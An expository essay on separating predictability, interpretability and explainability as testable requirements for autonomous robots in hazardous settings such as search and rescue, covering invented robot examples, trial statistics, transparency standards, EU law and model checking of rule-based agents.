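# Predictability, interpretability and explainability as separate requirements for autonomous systems in hazardous settings

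## What the three requirements are and how they differ

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Some of these machines work beside people where an error can kill someone, such as in a collapsed building, a fire or an operating theatre. The system's partner is the person who works with it and depends on what it does, such as a rescuer, an operator or a surgeon. A partner needs to know what the machine is likely to do (predictability), follow what it is doing (interpretability) and understand afterwards why it did it (explainability). In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, Verhagen (2026) found that researchers use such terms interchangeably or define one in terms of another. This confusion can do harm because some machines, and some animals, meet one requirement without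 meeting all the others.

Suppose a fire crew sends a robot down a smoke-filled corridor in an apartment block to look for people. Its partner, a rescuer, waits at the stairwell door with a tablet. The robot passes two doors, slows, stops at the third, then turns round and drives back towards her.

Before a rescuer sends a robot into a building, she needs to know whether it will enter smoke at all and what will make it turn back. If she expects it to give up in dense smoke, she sends it to another floor and puts a colleague with breathing apparatus in the corridor. When the robot is on its way back, she needs to know why. It may have given up on the corridor, be looking for a way round an obstacle, or have found someone. Search dogs in wilderness teams usually come back to fetch the handler after a find, according to a handler in Mott and Williams's *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand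 the Future of Wilderness Search*, and a designer might copy them. The rescuer has a few seconds to stop the robot, send it back, follow it or get out of its way.

Later, at the station, somebody has to find out why the machine turned. Smoke may have scattered its range sensor's beam, making the software register a wall. The casing may have reached a temperature limit, or the radio link may have dropped. Each cause would need a different repair, and each involves a decision made by a different person: the one who chose the sensor, set the limit or placed the radio relay.

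### The definitions and their uses

Predictability is how well a partner can tell, before the system acts, what it is likely to do. The partner uses these predictions to decide where to stand, which rooms to give the system, when to expect it back, and what to have ready in case it fails.

Interpretability is how well a partner can follow what the system is doing and what it is trying to achieve while it acts. The partner needs to understand both to decide whether to intervene. The rescuer at the stairwell door could see that the robot was driving towards her, but she could not tell why.

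Explainability is how well a person can establish, after an action, why the system took it. That person may be the system's partner, but may also be an engineer or accident investigator who was not present. People use the explanation to correct the system and to assign responsibility. Verhagen ties the second use to meaningful human control, the demand that people remain in control of AI systems and morally responsible for what those systems do. One condition of such control is that at least one designer or user properly understands the system's behaviour, so that its actions can be traced to a person. If nobody does, there can be gaps in culpability and public accountability.

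The rescuer has time only to glance at a tablet, whereas an inquiry can take months. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concludes that people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. It recommends leaving such explanations for quieter periods, such as when somebody is weighing a recommended course of action or reviewing an event afterwards.

All three properties depend on both the machine and the person working with it. Verhagen, who uses "interpretability" in a somewhat different sense, makes this point about it, saying that it depends on the user's background knowledge and state of mind. A robot may be predictable to the engineer who wrote its software but not to a volunteer who first encountered it that morning. A claim that a robot is predictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the partner and the operating envelope, meaning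 the stated conditions within which the claim holds.

The partner's mental model, her beliefs about how the system works and what it will do, links the three moments. She uses it to predict what the robot will do before it sets off and to interpret its movements once it is under way. When she learns why the robot turned back, she corrects the model, and her next prediction improves. The National Academies committee expects explanations to help mostly in this indirect way in fast operations, where people will base immediate decisions on real-time information. This is the committee's opinion rather than an experimental result, though it is consistent with the point about workload.

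Mental models go wrong in at least two ways. First, people who get no explanation tend to supply one, and Verhagen notes that they may credit the machine with beliefs, goals or intentions that it does not have. If smoke blinds a robot's sensor and a rescuer concludes that the robot "avoids heat", the rescuer will wrongly keep it out of hot rooms with clear air and send it into cool ones full of smoke. Second, a correct model can become outdated. Systems that learn change their behaviour over time, and the National Academies committee points out that operators of even conventional machines may hear little about a remote update.

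In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe systems that estimate a human partner's mental model. Such a system can act as she expects or send her information that changes her expectations. They add that the same technique could also be used to deceive her. Her feeling that she has understood the machine is therefore weak evidence that she has, and a test should check what she gets right about it.

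### Cases that have one and lack another

*Technology Enhanced Actual Situation Awareness Model for Dog Handlers* (Polikarpus et al., 2024) describes search dogs as long-established partners of first responders that can operate autonomously while they look for victims. Mott and Williams interviewed three people who handle such dogs in the mountains of the western United States, to help them think about robots that might one day do similar work.

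Handlers who know how weather affects scent can predict before setting out how well a dog is likely to work. On a hot day scent rises and is hard for the dog to follow, and dry air makes it harder still. At night the air cools and flows downhill, and trailing gets much easier. Handlers can also read the dog as it works. One of them, "David", described a trailing dog as having its nose down and its tail up, and moving at a certain speed. Another of his dogs used to sit down whenever it lost the scent and wait for the wind to change back. David found this sign difficult to learn, and he admits that he sometimes missed it. Handlers learn to read their dogs through practice, above all in double-blind trials, in which neither the handler nor the tester knows where the hidden person is.

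A dog cannot explain its behaviour to its handler. When the command post called the handler "Paul" at about two in the morning, he said he was 98 per cent confident that his dog was trailing the missing person up towards the continental divide, the opposite direction from the one witnesses had given. The post did not believe him and ordered him back, citing safety. The missing person had gone up to the divide, and died before searchers arrived. Paul blames the limited radio communication and people's ignorance of how dogs work. Another possible reason is that he could pass on only his own confidence. He could explain in general how dogs follow scent, but not what this dog had smelled at this spot, and the officers at the post had no mental model of the dog to fall back on. Yet Paul also guesses that the same officers would have accepted the same report from a robot without question, so the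 lack of reasons is unlikely to fully explain their disbelief.

Three interviews are thin evidence about dog handling in general, but they are enough to show that handlers can predict and read a dog that cannot give reasons, and that search teams rely on such dogs when lives are at risk. *Partners in Purpose* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, surveyed 183 search-and-rescue handlers online. They reported high trust in their dogs, but a handler can trust a dog and still misread it.

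A machine can follow a script that its human partner knows by heart and still leave her unable to tell what it is doing. Imagine a crawler that samples the air in a collapsed basement by repeating the same steps: drive to a marker, draw in a sample, purge the chamber, drive on. It has no display, and it stands still with its fan running both when it samples and when it purges. Each step lasts until a sensor reading settles, so she cannot tell the steps apart by timing them. If the purge blows contaminated air out of the side of the machine, she needs to know which step it is on before she kneels beside it. The National Academies committee found that most lists of what a transparent system should convey include its current state, meaning what it is doing and in which mode. The crawler example shows that a partner who knows the whole plan can still need that information.

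For the opposite pattern, take a drone that searches a damaged warehouse under the control of a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples and not from rules that somebody wrote down. Half-way across the hall it drops to knee height and shoots under a conveyor belt. Nobody had forecast this, and the operator who watched it had no idea what it was aiming at. The drone did, however, keep a complete event record: every camera frame, every command, and the exact version of the network that flew. Engineers replay the frames through that network on a bench and blank out parts of the picture one at a time. The dive disappears when they remove the reflection of a lamp in a puddle, and only then. (This case is invented too.)

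The drone is partly explainable, even though it gave no explanation itself. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines explainability in a way that allows one system to explain another. The National Academies committee warns that a deep, causal account of how such a network functions may not be possible. The engineers here have found a cause among the inputs, but they have not found out why training left the network with that weakness. Their finding may be enough to correct the drone, since they can add wet floors to the training examples. It may also be enough to investigate responsibility, since an investigator can now ask whether anyone tested the drone over a wet floor. It would not have been enough if the network had kept learning after the flight and nobody had saved the version that flew, because the replay would then have run a different controller.

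### Predictability is neither determinism nor reliability

A machine is deterministic if the same inputs, in the same internal state, always produce the same action. The drone's network was deterministic, which is why the replay worked, but its behavior still surprised everyone. An operator sees a wet floor, while the network receives a grid of brightness values, so two scenes that look alike to the operator can lead the network to opposite actions. Determinism therefore helps an engineer who has the record of a run far more than an operator who can only see the scene.

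A system can behave randomly and still be predictable. Suppose a search robot chooses left or right at random at every junction but always returns to the door within ten minutes. Its human partner can forecast very well when it will be back, but she can only give odds on which room it will be in after four minutes. The definition covers what the system is likely to do, so "left about half the time" is a correct forecast, though it may be useless. Predictability therefore depends on the question the partner has to answer, and a specification that omits this question is too vague to be of much use.

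Reliability is how often the system does its job. People confuse it with predictability because a machine that always succeeds is also predictable. But machines that sometimes fail can be equally reliable and still differ in predictability. Suppose two robots each search 100 rooms and fail to search 10 of them properly. The first fails in exactly the 10 rooms with standing water on the floor, and the second fails in 10 rooms that have nothing in common that a person could see. The robots are equally reliable, but the crew using the first only has to search the 10 wet rooms by hand. With the second, the crew must either search all 100 again or accept that one room in ten was not searched properly. Even a robot that failed in 15 rooms, all of them wet, would leave the crew better off than the second one.

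The dog's failure on a hot, dry afternoon is one such predictable failure, and handlers plan around it. A success rate is still useful. The National Academies committee cites research suggesting that operators should know a system's history or its general reliability at the task, and a review that found reliability information helps people rely on automation only as much as is warranted. But a crew can use a 90 per cent success rate only to estimate how many rooms to worry about, not to identify which ones.

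### Other vocabularies

The same words have other meanings in standards, suppliers' brochures and research papers. Leue and colleagues conclude that no universally applicable definition of explainability exists, so they build their own from four earlier ones. The schemes in the table matter most here.

| Vocabulary | Its terms | What divides them | Nearest terms here |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Display transparency; explainability | Real-time information against backward-looking information | Interpretability; explainability. Predictability comes under transparency as a whole |
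| Sanneman and Shah, as Verhagen reports them | Perception; comprehension; projection | What the system did or decided; why; what it might do next | Roughly interpretability, explainability and predictability, but without fixed times |
| Verhagen | Transparency; explainability | Disclosing information ("what") against clarifying it ("how" and "why") | No direct match; either can come before, during or after an action |
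| Machine learning | Model interpretability | Whether people can inspect how a model turns inputs into outputs | None; it describes the model and leaves the partner out |

The National Academies scheme is the closest to the one used here because it also distinguishes concepts by time. Its weakness for someone writing a specification is the term "transparency", which the committee adopts to mean both the understandability and the predictability of the system. Predictability covers the system's planned actions, their likely outcomes, its ability to cope with upcoming situations, and the uncertainty of all these projections. A supplier could build a good display of what the robot is doing now and call the product transparent without checking whether a partner can predict anything from it.

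Sanneman and Shah start from situation awareness, a concept from the study of pilots and other operators. The National Academies quote Endsley's definition, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends their meaning and projects their status into the near future. Sanneman and Shah say a system should support each step with a different kind of explanation. Projection resembles predictability, except that an operator projects continually, during the action as well as before it.

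Verhagen objects to calling all of this explanation, and distinguishes disclosure from clarification. Suppose a rescue robot in a collapsed house tells its partner that they should search the kitchen. It has disclosed a decision, and the partner can guess that something urgent is there. If the robot adds that its sensors show two trapped people, it has clarified the decision. In Verhagen's terms, disclosure makes a system interpretable and clarification makes it understandable. A statement about the robot's next move can do either, depending on whether it includes the reason.

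Verhagen then proposes, as a hypothesis for experiments to test, that disclosure alone is not enough for predictability. On this hypothesis, partners can predict a system once they understand it, and explanations give them that understanding. The rescue dog counts against at least the strict form of this claim, because handlers can predict the dog's behavior even though it never explains itself. Verhagen could reply that handlers do understand the dog, but gained that understanding from biology and blind trials. That seems right, and it leaves the weaker claim that predicting a system requires some understanding of it, whatever the source. Under this weaker claim, a specifier can require predictability and achieve it through training, without requiring the machine to explain itself.

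This section uses the full term "model interpretability" because "interpretability" alone could be taken to describe a system's behaviour. Verhagen cites work by Doran and colleagues, who call a system interpretable if users can see, study and understand how it maps inputs to outputs. A surgical robot could meet this definition by running on a dozen readable rules, yet the surgeon working with it might have no way of telling which rule is active. A dog's handler, by contrast, can follow its behaviour from moment to moment, although nobody can usefully inspect its brain. Sreedharan and colleagues apply "interpretable" to behaviour and count predictability as one form of it, alongside legibility (how quickly an observer can infer the goal) and explicability (how well the behaviour fits what the observer expected).

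### Why the division goes by time, and what it blurs

Time is a convenient way to separate the three requirements because it determines what a person can still do with the answer. Before the action she can change the plan, during it she can press the stop button, and afterwards she can change only the next mission. Separating the requirements by time also lets a tester know when to ask the question.

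Another reason to keep the requirements separate is that experts disagree about when operators should get their information. The National Academies committee reports that some argue systems that learn call for more real-time information, because the operator's mental model will often be out of date. Others hold that people in demanding military operations will be too overloaded to review what an AI system is doing, so they need the information beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The committee leaves the matter to research on particular kinds of operation. A specifier who writes a single requirement for "transparency" chooses the timing unintentionally, quite possibly in favour of whatever is easiest to build.

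The division is not strict, however, because explanations can come before an action. The committee notes in a footnote that someone who expects a question may answer it in advance, in which case the explanation precedes the action but still follows the decision. Leue and colleagues cite work on finding the best time to explain, whether before, during or after the event, based on how much attention the recipient can spare. These times also overlap on a long mission. When the robot has retreated from one corridor and the rescuer has to decide whether to send it down the next, the same fact explains what happened in the first corridor and helps predict what will happen in the second.

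In practice, information can be classified by when a person has to use it to answer a question, rather than by when it arrives. Suppose the tablet shows the notice "turns back when smoke hides the far wall" before the robot sets off. If the notice improves the rescuer's forecasts, it adds to predictability, even though it reads like an explanation. At the inquiry, the same notice counts as a faithful explanation only if it gives the actual reason the robot turned back that day. The notice could help the rescuer predict the robot's behaviour on a hundred missions and still be the wrong explanation for the mission under inquiry, because the robot turned back that day when its radio link dropped.

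## Writing each requirement so that it can be tested

Suppose a fire service's contract requires that a search robot "shall be transparent to its operator". The supplier could meet this requirement with a manual, and a tester would have nothing to measure, because it doesn't specify which operator, behaviour or moment it covers. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports on a seminar where one working group found the same problem with the word "explainable". The group concluded that a system can be explainable only to a given group of people about a given matter. In their example, a car's navigation system sends the driver off the motorway because of an accident ahead. The raw log of traffic messages explains the detour to an engineer, but an average driver needs a symbol on the map or a short text, even though all of these carry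 the same information. Another group at the seminar added a goal to the definition, such as removing a bug, so that a tester can measure how much an explanation helps the recipient achieve that goal.

Predictability and interpretability need the same treatment. Writing any of the three requirements mostly means specifying who, what and what for, and a list of hazards is a good source of answers.

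### From a hazard to a requirement

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines. The project team listed the ways a drone could do harm, such as flying too close to a wall, hitting mine equipment and, at worst, causing a fire or an explosion. They derived safety requirements from this list and concentrated on making the drone retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as a lost signal.

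Those requirements concern the drone. A specifier can then go through the same list of hazards again and ask whether someone could prevent or limit each harm by knowing something, and when they would need to know it. For instance, anyone standing in the tunnel behind a returning drone needs to expect it. Knowledge doesn't help with other hazards, so if a battery can catch fire without warning, the mine needs a different battery.

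A robot backing out of a smoky corridor could knock down a firefighter kneeling in the doorway. The person who must predict that the robot will turn back is the firefighter, not the operator standing by the stairs. The conditions include the thickness of the smoke, the width of the corridor, the firefighter's training and whether she can see the robot at all. How early she must predict the move depends on how long she needs to get up and step aside, and how accurately depends on how often the fire service can accept the robot surprising someone. After settling these points, the specifier chooses a test and a pass mark. She should fix both before anyone sees a result, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that a score of 86 per cent was good enough.

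The answers fit into one sentence:

> Within [operating envelope], [a person with stated training and information] shall [forecast, state or establish] [a behaviour, goal or cause] within [a time limit], correctly in at least [pass mark] of [trials of a stated kind], judged against [an answer key].

The opening words follow a pattern that Farrell and colleagues find in many specifications of autonomous systems, where engineers assume that some properties hold and guarantee others on that condition. Here the assumptions cover the person as well as the building, because a requirement that holds for a rested volunteer in a quiet room may not hold for a firefighter wearing gloves and listening to a radio. The envelope will usually be narrow, which does harm mainly when the buyer forgets about it. According to the same report, most autonomous systems now in service work reliably only within bounded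 settings, and this is often a sensible engineering choice.

A test needs correct answers to check against, and this is easy to overlook. A forecast can be checked against what the robot then does. A statement about the robot's goal can be checked only if somebody knows what the goal was at that moment, so the supplier must make the software log it. Farrell and colleagues warn that testers may lack complete ground truth in partly unpredictable settings, and they recommend writing requirements for testability explicitly and early. A fire service that waits until testing begins to ask for a goal log may find that no single variable in the software corresponds to a goal.

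Leue and colleagues propose nine requirements under the general one that a system be explainable. Several match slots in the template, including the target group, the context and the timing. Two concern the answer key. An explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its context, and it must measurably help the recipient to understand. The requirement for provably correct models is very demanding for a robot in smoke. Leue and colleagues concede that models of context are always idealised, and nobody has a provably correct model of how smoke will move through a burning flat. Engineers can instead obtain a replay that confirms the stated cause, though this is weaker evidence than a proof. The requirement to help the recipient can go into a contract once somebody chooses the measure.

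### Asking people what they need to know

If engineers draw up the hazard list, it will contain their guesses about what other people do not know. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022), written with nuclear sites in mind, argues that designers should consult representative samples of everyone whose trust depends on the explanations. The 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues names more groups, including regulators, lawyers, standards bodies and people who are affected by the system but do not use it, such as the person lying behind the door in a search. The report also recommends involving machine-learning specialists early, because people outside the field may ask for things that the components cannot do.

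Asking people directly which explanations they would like is unlikely to work well if they have never used the machine. In *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) instead presented 16 people with scenarios from safety-critical nuclear work, asked what they would want to know, and compared the answers with the way people explain things to each other. Luckcuck and colleagues also point to a method that uses vignettes, short stories about ethical requirements, to get round people's habit of giving respectable answers. Vignettes might suit a fire service, because a firefighter may be more willing to say that a firefighter in a story would ignore the tablet than to tell his chief that he would ignore it himself.

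Operators, regulators and investigators ask different questions. Luckcuck and colleagues concentrate on two: "Why did you do that instead of this?" and "Why can't you do this?" An operator who has just watched a robot take an odd route will ask the first. A nuclear inspector will ask the second, to check that a robot will not choose to break a safety rule such as keeping its distance from drums of waste. The inspector's question belongs under predictability, although it sounds like a request for an explanation, because she uses the answer to forecast what the robot will do.

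The balance between the requirements also depends on the project. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, a University of York guidance page that uses "interpretability" in its machine-learning sense, contrasts a project in which accidents must be explained for legal reasons with one in which no accident is permissible. Prediction may take priority in the second. Ward's checklist covers what needs explaining, when and to whom. It distinguishes developers, who mostly need the general logic of a model, from end users, who need to understand individual decisions.

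Investigators are perhaps the easiest group to consult well. The specifier can give them an invented accident with a sample event record and ask which of their questions they cannot answer from the record. The difficulty with operators is time, and Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that a less detailed explanation may be appropriate in an emergency. The operator and the investigator may therefore need two versions of the same explanation, and the short one must still name the right cause.

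All these methods find out what people want, which may not be what helps them. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that referred to the goal of a behaviour. The team that ran the larger study suspected that people may have preferred these explanations because they were longer and more detailed. Both teams also built their systems before consulting users. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft transparency standard, cites a finding that explanations made people over-confident in a model. A specifier can use interviews to decide whom to test and about what, but still needs to run the test.

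### Three requirements for a smoke-search robot

This example and its figures are invented. A fire service is buying a small tracked robot to search flats and offices for people. The operating envelope covers a single floor, visibility between one and ten metres, air below 60°C at the robot's height, and a crew with two hours of training. The robot has six actions: continue along the corridor, enter a room, stop and scan, turn back, wait for a command, and signal a find. After the hazard review and the interviews, the service writes three requirements.

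The robot meets the predictability requirement if, in at least 90 per cent of trials, a crew member correctly names its next action before the action begins. In each trial, the robot must choose an action, and the crew member knows the search plan and can see what she would see from the doorway.

*Interpretability.* While also answering the radio, the operator states the robot's current goal within five seconds of a change of plan, and is right in at least 90 per cent of trials.

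A system meets the explainability requirement if a reviewer who was not present identifies a cause of a specified action within one working day, using only the event record, and replay confirms that cause in at least 90 per cent of trials.

The first requirement restricts the trials to points of choice. If the testers stopped the robot at random moments, it might be carrying on along the corridor in 80 per cent of them, and a crew member who always answered "carry on" would score 80 per cent without knowing anything about the robot. The contract should also state how often each action will come up in the test, so that turning back, the action most likely to hurt someone, is not tested in only two trials out of a hundred.

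The five-second limit in the second requirement is based on the distance between the crew and the robot. At half a metre per second, the robot can travel two and a half metres before the operator has to know what it is doing, so crews stay at least that far from it. A faster robot would need a shorter limit or a larger gap. The requirement includes radio traffic because an operator with nothing else to do will read a tablet much better than he would at a fire.

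To test the third requirement, engineers replay the run without the cause the reviewer named and check whether the action changes, as in the warehouse drone case. As a control, they also replay it with something else of similar size removed. If the reviewer answers "cannot tell", that counts as wrong because it would not help an inquiry.

A single pass mark is not enough, because some errors do more harm than others. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that does less harm if it mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign than if it mistakes it for a 30 mph limit. Similarly, a crew member loses little if she expects the robot to scan a room and it enters instead, but she may be injured if she expects it to carry on and it reverses into her. The service therefore adds a separate limit to the first requirement: crews may fail to predict a turn towards them in fewer than 1 per cent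 of the trials that contain one.

### How many trials are enough

Farrell and colleagues list how many tests are enough among the field's open problems, because autonomous systems meet situations that nobody foresaw. Statistical analysis can determine only how much a given number of trials establishes about further trials of the same kind.

The 1 per cent limit is the simpler case. Suppose crews miss a dangerous turn with a true probability *p*, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time, and solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The answer is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

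*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten clean trials leave a failure rate of up to 26 per cent possible, 30 leave 9.5 per cent and 100 leave just under 3 per cent. The service needs 299 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent. If crews miss one turn, it needs about 473 trials with no second miss. It has to plan for that possibility beforehand, because a tester who carries on until the figures look right no longer has a 95 per cent bound.

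Three hundred near-collisions are a lot for a fire service to rehearse. Simulators are an obvious alternative, but they have limits too. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robot arm for catching space debris in which some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limitations of the physical hardware.

The 90 per cent requirements allow for errors, so they need a different calculation. A buyer who only compares the score with the pass mark in a small test will regularly accept robots that fall short. For example, if crews can forecast the robot only 85 per cent of the time, they have a 40 per cent chance of scoring 90 per cent or better in 20 trials, and a 22 per cent chance in 50.

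The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with a measured proportion. For each possible true rate, the tester works out how far scores typically stray from it in *n* trials, and keeps the rate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of these typical distances (standard errors), which covers about 95 per cent of outcomes. With *s* as the observed score and *z* = 1.96, the two ends of the range are:

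[ *s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Suppose the requirement is that crews answer correctly at least 90 per cent of the time, and they give 46 right answers in 50 trials. Their score is 92 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 81 to 97 per cent, so the true rate could easily be below 90. The robot has not met the requirement, because the lower end of the interval has to reach 90 per cent. The table gives the smallest number of right answers needed for this.

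| Trials | Fewest right answers that pass | Score | Lower end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 92.9% |
| 100 | 96 | 96% | 90.2% |
| 200 | 189 | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| 400 | 372 | 93% | 90.1% |

This rule protects the crew, but it often fails good robots. A robot whose behaviour crews forecast correctly 95 per cent of the time should pass, yet it would fail a test of 100 trials 56 per cent of the time. At a true rate of 98 per cent, it would pass about 95 per cent of the time. A supplier with a good but not outstanding robot should therefore ask for a longer test. The buyer should not let the supplier repeat short tests until the robot passes, because a robot with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent has only a 2.4 per cent chance of passing one test of 100 trials, but a 21 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

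Both calculations assume that trials are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. One firefighter's answers resemble each other because they all depend on whether she has understood how the robot behaves. Suppose 30 crew members do ten trials each and get 282 of the 300 right. If the trials are treated as independent, the confidence interval for the 94 per cent score has a lower end of 90.7 per cent, and the robot passes. Statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's answers. With *r* at 0.2, a figure invented for this example, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 107 independent ones. The lower end drops to 87.8 per cent, and the robot fails. It is therefore usually better to recruit more people than to run more trials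 with each. It is also usually better to test in more buildings, because 300 runs in one training block provide very little evidence about how the robot will perform elsewhere.

### What standards and EU law cover

Someone writing requirements might look for pass marks in a standard. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard IEEE 7001-2021 defines five levels of transparency for each of five groups: users, certifiers, investigators, expert advisers in legal proceedings and the wider public. Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version, for robots, of the draft standard's levels for two of these groups.

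For users, level 1 is a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive simulation or visualisation of the same material. At level 3 the user can ask the robot "Why did you just do that?", and at level 4 "What would you do if…?" The draft left level 5 undefined. Levels 1, 2 and 4 serve predictability, and level 3 serves explainability. None of these levels displays what the robot is currently trying to do. In the paper's worked example of a hospital cleaning robot, lights and sounds that show its current activity appear under the heading for the general public.

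The levels for investigators build on each other. Level 1 is a recording of the robot's surroundings, and level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements. Level 3 adds the robot's main decisions, level 4 its reasons for them, and level 5 tools for viewing the log. The smoke robot's third requirement needs at least the level 2 log, plus a copy of the software version that was running, which the shortened levels do not mention. The reasons logged at level 4 would help the reviewer, but the system generates them itself, and the drafters debated whether such interpretations could introduce biases or errors.

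An assessor under this scheme decides only whether a feature is demonstrably present, so a robot could reach level 4 for users with a what-if function that doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour more accurately. A product also complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and Winfield and colleagues themselves call a bare claim of compliance misleading. In their worked example, the imaginary manufacturer has to write down why it does not need the higher levels for users and investigators, which is a practice worth copying.

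In September 2025 ISO/IEC (2025) published the technical specification TS 6254, on the explainability and interpretability of machine-learning models and AI systems. It describes methods for explaining what stakeholders want to know about a system's behaviour, outputs and results. Once a specifier has written the requirement, she can use TS 6254 to look for techniques.

European aviation guidance comes closer to the division by time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) separates explanations for engineers and investigators from those that pilots and other end users need while they work. It defines explainability partly by timing and level of detail. Applicants also have to describe the conditions in which the system will operate, which sets the range of conditions for a predictability test. The paper covers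 machine learning that assists people or works with them in a team, and leaves more advanced automation to later guidance. It has no equivalent of the 90 per cent mark.

The EU AI Act (2024) is binding law, but most of the duties relevant here apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Four of its articles relate to the three requirements.

| Article | Content | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|
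| 12 | Automatic logging of events over the system's lifetime | Explainability: secures a record, but not that anyone can find the cause in it |
| 13 | Instructions on capabilities, limits and accuracy; operation clear enough for the organisation using the system to interpret its output | Predictability, and some interpretability |
| 14 | Design that lets people monitor the system, notice faults, and override or stop it | Interpretability |
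| 86 | A right for affected people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them | Explainability, for the person affected |

Article 86 fits a search robot badly because it concerns decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a refusal of credit or benefits. A robot's turn in a corridor is unlikely to have such effects. The other three cover relevant subjects, but they contain no figures for what people must get right. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke and others, who found the Act's provisions too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability.

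The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). It postponed the Act's high-risk duties, including Articles 12 to 14, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, in a section on remedies, and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only Annex III systems, so anyone who means to rely on it before December 2027 should take legal advice on whether it already has effect. A fire service that buys a robot before these dates can still write equivalent duties into the contract, with its own pass marks.

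## Testing predictability

The fire service's contract requires crew members to name the smoke robot's next action correctly in at least 90 per cent of trials. Suppose the supplier responds with a mathematical proof that the robot never drives within half a metre of a person it has detected. The proof may be valuable, but it establishes a limit on what the robot can do, not whether crew members can forecast its next action. A robot could keep its distance from everyone and still turn left, right or back for reasons no firefighter would guess. Conversely, handlers can forecast a search dog's behaviour quite well, although nobody can prove where it will not go.

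*Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2017), a survey of ways to help people trust autonomous machines appropriately, makes a similar distinction. It calls evidence that a system meets its specification a "hard assurance", and notes that such evidence is useful for certification but that users often cannot relate to it. A "soft assurance" is something about the system that affects how far a user trusts it, for example by indicating how competent or predictable it is. A machine that can injure people usually needs both a bound and a forecasting test. The bound protects the firefighter if she guesses wrong, and good forecasts let her work without constantly watching the robot.

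### Proving what a rule-based program will decide

In some robots, a program of explicit rules makes the high-level decisions, and neural networks do only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend this division for hazardous sites, with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent as the program. The agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true of itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. It chooses among plans that engineers wrote beforehand.

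Engineers can examine such a program by model checking, which covers every course the program could take instead of a sample of runs. They usually check a model of the system, but *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a way to check the program itself. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for agents written in the language Gwendolen. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that AJPF checks the code the robot will run, but does so before the mission, so it does not slow the robot down.

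Suppose the smoke robot has an agent of this kind (the details are invented). The engineers first list the facts that the sensors can report to it: the smoke is dense, the casing is too hot, a person is ahead, the radio link is up. Each can be true or false, which gives 16 combinations at every decision. Next they write down a property that should hold, such as "whenever the agent believes that the smoke is dense, it will eventually believe that it is back at the door". *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) sets out the formal language for such statements, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually" and terms for the agent's actions, intentions and perceptions.

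AJPF then explores the orders in which the facts could change. Ten decisions allow about a trillion sequences, but a model checker does not need to follow each one separately, because it detects when the program returns to a state already examined. The result is either a proof or a counterexample, which is a sequence that breaks the property. Here the counterexample is a person detector that flickers. Each time it switches on, the agent abandons its retreat to signal a find, and each time it switches off, the agent starts planning the retreat again, so the robot never gets out. Testers could have run the robot for weeks without encountering a flicker with the timing that causes this failure. The engineers change the rule so that the robot signals once and keeps retreating, then run the checker again.

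This time the proof succeeds if the engineers also assume that driving towards the door eventually gets the robot there. That assumption is about the building, and the checker can't test it. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains that AJPF can check the agent together with its environment if the environment is also a Java program. Nobody can write a burning flat as a Java program, so engineers write a simplified version. The proof covers only what they include, so if they leave out wet floors, it doesn't cover a flat that has them.

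The property also concerns what the agent believes. If smoke blinds the range sensor, the agent may believe it is at the door when it is halfway down the corridor, and the property will still be true. And "eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that takes three hours to come out satisfies the property, even though that is longer than its battery would last or the crew would wait.

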